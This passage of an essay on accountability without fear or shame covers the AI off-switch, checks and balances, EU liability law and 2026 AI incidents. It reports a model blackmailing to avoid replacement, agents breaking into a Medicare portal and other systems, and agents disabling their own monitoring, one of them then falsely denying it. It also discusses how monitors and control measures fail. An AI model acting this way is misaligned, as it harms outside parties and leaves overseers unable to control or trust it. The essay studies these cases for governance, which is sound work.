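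Bryson, who thinks modular design can keep machines from suffering, reaches a similar conclusion out of concern for human beings. In a 2010 essay she argued that we are responsible for what we put into robots and should not make any that we would owe anything to, so companies should not sell them. Her position avoids creating victims, but it also gives up suffering as a way to control machines. She accepts this because she would hold the manufacturers responsible instead.

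TechSpot reported in December 2026 that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had called protecting the welfare of AI models "very dangerous". He argued that models which learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. If he is right, his warning applies even more to homeostatic machines, whose designers want them to care about their own condition above almost everything else.

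The blackmail experiment partly supports Suleyman, since it shows what a model may do when it treats its own replacement as an emergency. But his policy of avoiding the subject of welfare in training might not prevent this. Anthropic found that Claude inherited its emotion vectors largely from its first stage of training, on human writing, in which people and fictional characters often fight for their lives. A model could therefore learn to act as though its survival mattered even if its developers never told it so. Anthropic also warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression may merely teach it to hide its internal states.

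### Rights and the off-switch

If a machine could suffer, it might have a claim to rights, and many people fear that a right to exist would make it illegal to switch the machine off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) lists Suleyman, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark among those who recently raised this concern. Alexander and Simon argue, based on American law, that even an AI with the full rights of a natural person could be subject to a mandatory off-switch.

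Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch from a kill switch. A kill switch deletes the AI for good, which would be hard to reconcile with a right to continued existence. An off-switch suspends the AI and stores its current state and its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that it can later resume. Courts already balance one person's rights against other people's safety, and they require fair procedures before or after the state takes away someone's liberty. Alexander and Simon argue that the same principles would allow a dangerous AI to be suspended in almost every situation where safety required it, with periodic or continual review of whether it was still a threat.

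Suspension might be easier to justify than prison. A prisoner ages, and her children grow up without her, but an AI that experienced nothing while suspended could in principle continue from where it stopped. It could still lose a great deal if its work had a deadline or if people it knew died in the meantime. A stored AI also poses a danger that a deleted one does not, because somebody could steal it or restart it too soon.

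Alexander and Simon do not want rights for current language models, which they think fail the usual tests for being a person, and they do not recommend building anything that would pass. They offer their proposal as a backup in case a ban fails. This is a good answer to the claim that rights would make an off-switch unlawful. Suleyman's point about control is separate, because a court order does not stop a machine that has copied itself to a server abroad. Alexander and Simon respond that an AI with rights would have less reason to resist, and they compare it to a cooperative suspect, whom security officers can bring in more easily and safely.

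That response fits what is known about desperate rulers, who are more willing to leave office when they expect a safe retirement. In the blackmail test, Alex expected another system to replace it. Researchers could repeat the test but promise the model a temporary suspension, a hearing and a good chance of returning, and see whether blackmail became less common. The model would have to believe the promise, and it would have only its developers' word for it.

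## What can institutions put in place of fear and shame?

An off-switch stops a machine whether or not the machine minds, and several much older checks on human power also work regardless of what the power-holder feels. An official authorized to stop only twenty payments a day cannot stop a twenty-first, even if he fears no punishment. When a court annuls a minister's decree, the decree is void even if the minister feels no embarrassment. If checks like these could do everything that prison, poverty and disgrace do now, it would matter much less whether power-holders could suffer.

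### Threats and barriers

Fines, prison sentences, elections and bad publicity give power-holders a reason to behave, so they fail against anyone who does not mind those outcomes. Other checks restrict what the holder can do, whatever its motives. Limits on authority put some acts beyond the holder's power, a second-signature requirement divides one power between two holders, and a veto lets someone else block a decision. Revocation and incapacitation take the power away. People must know about a decision to veto or reverse it, so records support these checks even though they restrain nobody by themselves.

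Barriers of this kind could have protected many of the families who wrongly lost Child Benefit. HMRC could have been required to keep paying each claimant until they replied, or to pause after the first 500 suspensions while someone checked a sample. Either rule would have limited the damage to the same extent whether a frightened official, an indifferent contractor or a program made the decisions.

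Elections depend only partly on the fear of losing office. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1999 that voters can use them either to punish poor performance or to select better people. Punishment works only on a minister who wants to stay in office. Selection removes a bad minister even if she is glad to go, but only after she has done the harm.

Philip Pettit distinguishes sanctions from screens in *Republicanism* (1997). Sanctions make an option more or less attractive, while screens determine who gets an office and which options are open to them. Pettit would try screens first. He argues that penalties designed for the worst officials make decent ones feel that everybody takes them for crooks, and that some of them will start to act like crooks as a result.

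Threats cover cases nobody foresaw, whereas a barrier stops only what its designer thought of. A law against fraud, for example, applies to frauds that no one has invented yet. Barriers also get in the way of good decisions. The official who can stop only twenty payments a day cannot stop a gang claiming for a thousand imaginary children. Societies can give judges, ministers and police officers wide discretion partly because they can punish them for misusing it. The less a power-holder responds to threats, the less discretion societies can safely give it, and the less useful it will be.

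### Madison's engine

James Madison's *Federalist 51* (1788), written to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution, is the classic argument for restraining power by structure. Madison had already argued in *Federalist 48* that writing down the limits of each branch of government was not enough, because an ambitious legislature would ignore such "parchment barriers".

Much of *Federalist 51* describes how to divide power. Each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and should not control their pay. The legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, so Madison splits it into two houses with different methods of election. He also divides power between the states and the federal government.

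Madison did not expect this structure to work by itself. The "great security", he writes, is to give officials both the constitutional means and the "personal motives" to resist encroachment by the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and an official's own interests must be tied to the rights of his office. A senator will then defend the Senate's powers because they are also his own. Madison concedes that this is an unflattering view of human nature and says the policy makes up for "the defect of better motives".

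The veto shows why the motives matter. It can block a law whatever the legislators feel about it, but only if the president wants to use it. Madison doubted that an absolute veto would be safe or sufficient, though it looked like the natural defence for a weak executive. He thought a president might not use it firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

Madison's system therefore needs officials who want something, but it is less clear that they must be afraid. An official who pursued power calmly would still defend his office for as long as he wanted to keep it. Madison thought it was dangerous for judges to be vulnerable. The other branches would have to help appoint them, but permanent tenure would soon destroy any sense of dependence on the people who chose them. He does discuss fear near the end of the essay, where he argues that even the strong accept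 government because of "the uncertainty of their condition". This argument is close to Hobbes, and it explains why people have a government more than how its branches restrain one another.

Officials can lose the motive to check one another while keeping all the constitutional means that Madison gave them. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politicians are loyal mainly to their party. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, many members of Congress gain more from the president's success than from defending Congress against him.

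Dividing power among programs could fail in a similar way. Suppose a benefits agency uses one AI system to decide claims and another to audit the decisions. If both are copies of the same model, the auditor may share the first system's blind spots, or even its goals. The agency could give the auditor a goal of its own, such as finding as many wrong decisions as possible. This would keep Madison's principle without relying on anything like human ambition. But it would work only as long as the two systems' goals really conflicted, which is harder to check in machines than in people.

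Madison also relied on variety. He thought that in a large republic with many interests and religious sects, a majority would seldom unite behind an unjust plan. Schmitz and Bryson make a similar point about public offices, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. He argues that a bureaucracy is stable partly because its officials have different moral convictions, so some of them will question an instruction or report it to outsiders. Schmitz and Bryson warn that replacing many of these officials with AI could leave a government less able to resist extreme policies, even ones from a legitimate source. In their view, giving the systems different artificial personalities would not help, because an operator can change those at any time.

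### Control by the people affected

Pettit argues in *Republicanism* that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if that never happens. A slave whose kind master leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. On this view, the master's capacity to suffer makes no difference, because freedom depends on whether people subject to power can control how others use it.

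*On the People's Terms* (2012) illustrates the idea with a man who drinks too much. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only with twenty-four hours' notice. That evening he asks for it back, and she refuses. She obstructs him but does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions.

A time lock could do the friend's job. It cannot mind what happens to it, yet the man controls it at least as well as he controls her, since she might relent or decide to keep the key. Control itself therefore does not require a vulnerable power-holder, only one that acts as the controllers direct and loses its power when they withdraw it.

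Unlike a time lock, a government can refuse to give up power. Pettit says that citizens' control must not depend on their rulers' good will. He considers it secure when the people are disposed to resist a government that ignores them and the government is averse to that resistance. This seems to make accountability depend on vulnerability again, since rulers who minded nothing would have no reason to be averse to resistance.

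The people a ruler depends on might still bring him down even if he feels no fear. Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that a sultan of Egypt could drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards by their opinion. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave falls when officials and soldiers stop obeying him. This can happen whether or not he dreads it, as long as he depends on people who can desert him. A ruler who replaced clerks and soldiers with obedient software would depend on fewer people, and would be harder to remove however much he could suffer.

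In Pettit's theory, it also matters who can turn a program off. If a contractor can turn off the program that stopped a family's benefit, the contractor controls the program, and the family has no control over it unless a court, a minister or a regulator can make the contractor act on their behalf. Pettit wants citizens to have an equal share in controlling their government and to be able to contest particular decisions as well as vote. By that standard, a program is not accountable to the people it affects just because a company can turn it off.

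### Keeping a human answerable

The main alternative to restraining artificial agents directly is to hold a person or company accountable for everything the agents do. Schmitz and Bryson develop this approach for public bodies. They worry about "ethics sinks", arrangements in which people mistakenly treat a machine as responsible and so fail to notice that nobody is. In their view, ethics sinks are never an inevitable result of using AI, but result from somebody designing or buying a system that has them.

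Their framework has three conditions:

- There must be clear and just lines of human accountability. If software helps to stop a benefit, a named official must answer for the decision, and that official must answer in turn to somebody whom voters can remove.
- The people whose work the software supports must be able to verify that it is working correctly. They don't have to understand its inner workings. If a system claims to have found the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read the documents and see whether it is right.
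- Public bodies should introduce AI only where it does not weaken their ability to carry out the law faithfully or to keep the state working over the long term. These aims can conflict. Software that applies a new policy overnight makes an office more responsive to parliament, but removes some of the slowness that protects people from rash policies.

Other philosophers have proposed censuring artificial agents by modifying, isolating or deleting them. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this no more attributes responsibility than swatting a fly does, and that an agent may have no concept of deletion to fear. This is a fair objection to calling such measures punishment, but institutions can still use them as barriers because they can stop the agent.

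Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, apply the same approach to private companies. They complain that AI companies treat a chatbot's words as protected speech when a government wants to regulate them, and as the machine's own doing when somebody sues. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own mistakes. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

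Their reason for denying machines free speech resembles the deterrence claim. In their view, the First Amendment assumes that other people can persuade, shame or jail a speaker. They want Congress to make companies liable for the outputs of automated systems they build or deploy, to treat feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement as the platform's own conduct, and to require disclosure when a machine has generated political messages.

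Stanger and Schneier allow one exception to liability, when a human adopts the AI's output as their own. This is sensible for a novelist who uses AI to draft a chapter. But a company could hire someone to adopt ten thousand decisions a day, and that person would then shield the company from claims by the people it harmed.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and that it had done too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine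 that usually works. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The driver was at fault, but her capacity for fear and shame did little to make the car safe. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that companies routinely market systems as autonomous while relying on annotators, moderators and junior operators to correct them, and that these workers then carry the liability. Some systems also act faster than any supervisor can intervene. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide that oversight. He thought such rules could do harm by making governments comfortable with algorithms they should not use.

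Schmitz and Bryson share this worry and cite Elish. Their second condition would rule out a supervisor who cannot check the system, and the word "just" in their first would rule out blaming a junior clerk for a minister's purchase. The objection is therefore mainly to blaming the wrong person. It is harder to answer when there is no right person to blame because the harm came from many people's reasonable choices. The law can still make the company pay without proof that anyone was at fault. That compensates the victim and gives the company a reason to take care, but it brings back the difficulties of deterring companies, including those with too little money to pay.

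### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal requirement of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Software that a public authority uses to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits counts as high-risk, so a European agency that automated decisions like HMRC's would fall under these rules.

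The Act relies on the power to stop the system and does not require the overseer to be at risk of losing anything. Its fines fall mostly on the organisations that supply and use the system.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. A second group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. The oversight duties have not changed. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

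The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If a company withholds relevant evidence, or the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume some of what the victim would otherwise have to show.

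The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a family whose benefit stopped because of faulty software could not use it to recover the money. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over other kinds of harm, but the European Commission has withdrawn it.

Some American states have ruled out holding the software itself responsible. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person. Such laws prevent a company from blaming a program as a separate legal person, but they do not assign responsibility to anyone else. Since January 2026, California has instead barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending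 a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

None of these laws depends on whether AI can suffer. If someone proved that it can, legislators could still keep them all, although the laws denying personhood would be much harder to defend.

### What happened in 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke into computer systems, and companies responded mainly by building better barriers. OpenAI's *Control Room*, an account from November, describes a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, model output stops too. This is a sound principle for any barrier, since an agent gains nothing by disabling a switch if doing so also turns the agent off.

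The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. A breach of an Australian government website shows how long that can take. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of runs. A faster switch would not have helped in the meantime, because nobody had noticed the breach.

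OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days. Everyone involved in these delays could feel fear and shame. Government staff worried in their messages that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, but worry about embarrassment evidently did not guarantee a fast response.

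Containment restrains an agent even when nobody is watching. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, says that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. But a barrier works only if people build it properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

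Another weakness of monitoring is that the agent may be able to interfere with it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two incidents from October. One agent working on a repair had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and took this as a reason to disable automatic alerts to the security team. A second agent, moving a program to a new system, removed the monitoring so that the program would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

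Fear probably would not have prevented the first incident, because the agent seems to have misunderstood its orders, as an anxious employee also might. A better remedy is to keep the alerts where the agent has no permission to change them. The false denial is more troubling. An employee who lied about removing a safety device would risk dismissal, and most would feel ashamed when colleagues found out. When an agent risks neither, investigators need a record that it did not write and cannot edit. Bovens defined accountability partly as a duty to explain one's conduct, but an explanation is of little use to investigators who cannot check it.

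Having to show records to an outsider can lead a company to look at them more carefully. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and they contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR did not have to punish anyone for this to happen, although Anthropic's staff may well have cared what METR would think.

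Outside reviewers see only what a company shows them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

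Replacing fear with barriers poses a serious problem. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, it will become less safe as it improves, unless the barriers improve as quickly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet audit this kind of risk, because there are no settled methods for measuring it. A model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accepts that developers should have to document their safety arguments before they continue training their most advanced models, but it treats the rigour of safety arguments in aviation or nuclear power as a goal to work towards.

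METR gained better access for a second review in November, this time of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the removals affected METR's findings. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

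### Who watches, and what they stand to lose

An automatic stop can work without anyone's attention, but people still decide what should trigger it, investigate the alarms and choose when to restart. They need a reason to do this well, such as fear of dismissal, pride in the work or concern for whoever might get hurt. Madison made the same point about the veto, which is useless if the person who holds it won't use it.

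Having something to lose can also make an overseer worse at the job. An engineer who halts an expensive training run may annoy her managers and delay a product, and she may suffer for it if the alarm turns out to be false. If she ignores a real alarm, the harm may fall on strangers in another country. She is vulnerable to her managers, not to the people her mistake would harm. A reviewer who needs a company's permission to see its records is in a similar position. This is why Madison wanted judges to stop depending on whoever appointed them. An overseer likewise needs protection from the organisation she oversees, as well as a duty to answer to somebody outside it.

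Australia plans to apply some of that outside pressure. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. A government review also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

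Such an offence would apply to the company that made the agent, not to the agent itself, and the company's managers can fear a conviction even if their software cannot. It would give them a reason to build good barriers without requiring legislators to know which barriers are best. But it would work only if someone found out what the agent did, and OpenAI itself took almost two months to record its agent's actions in June.
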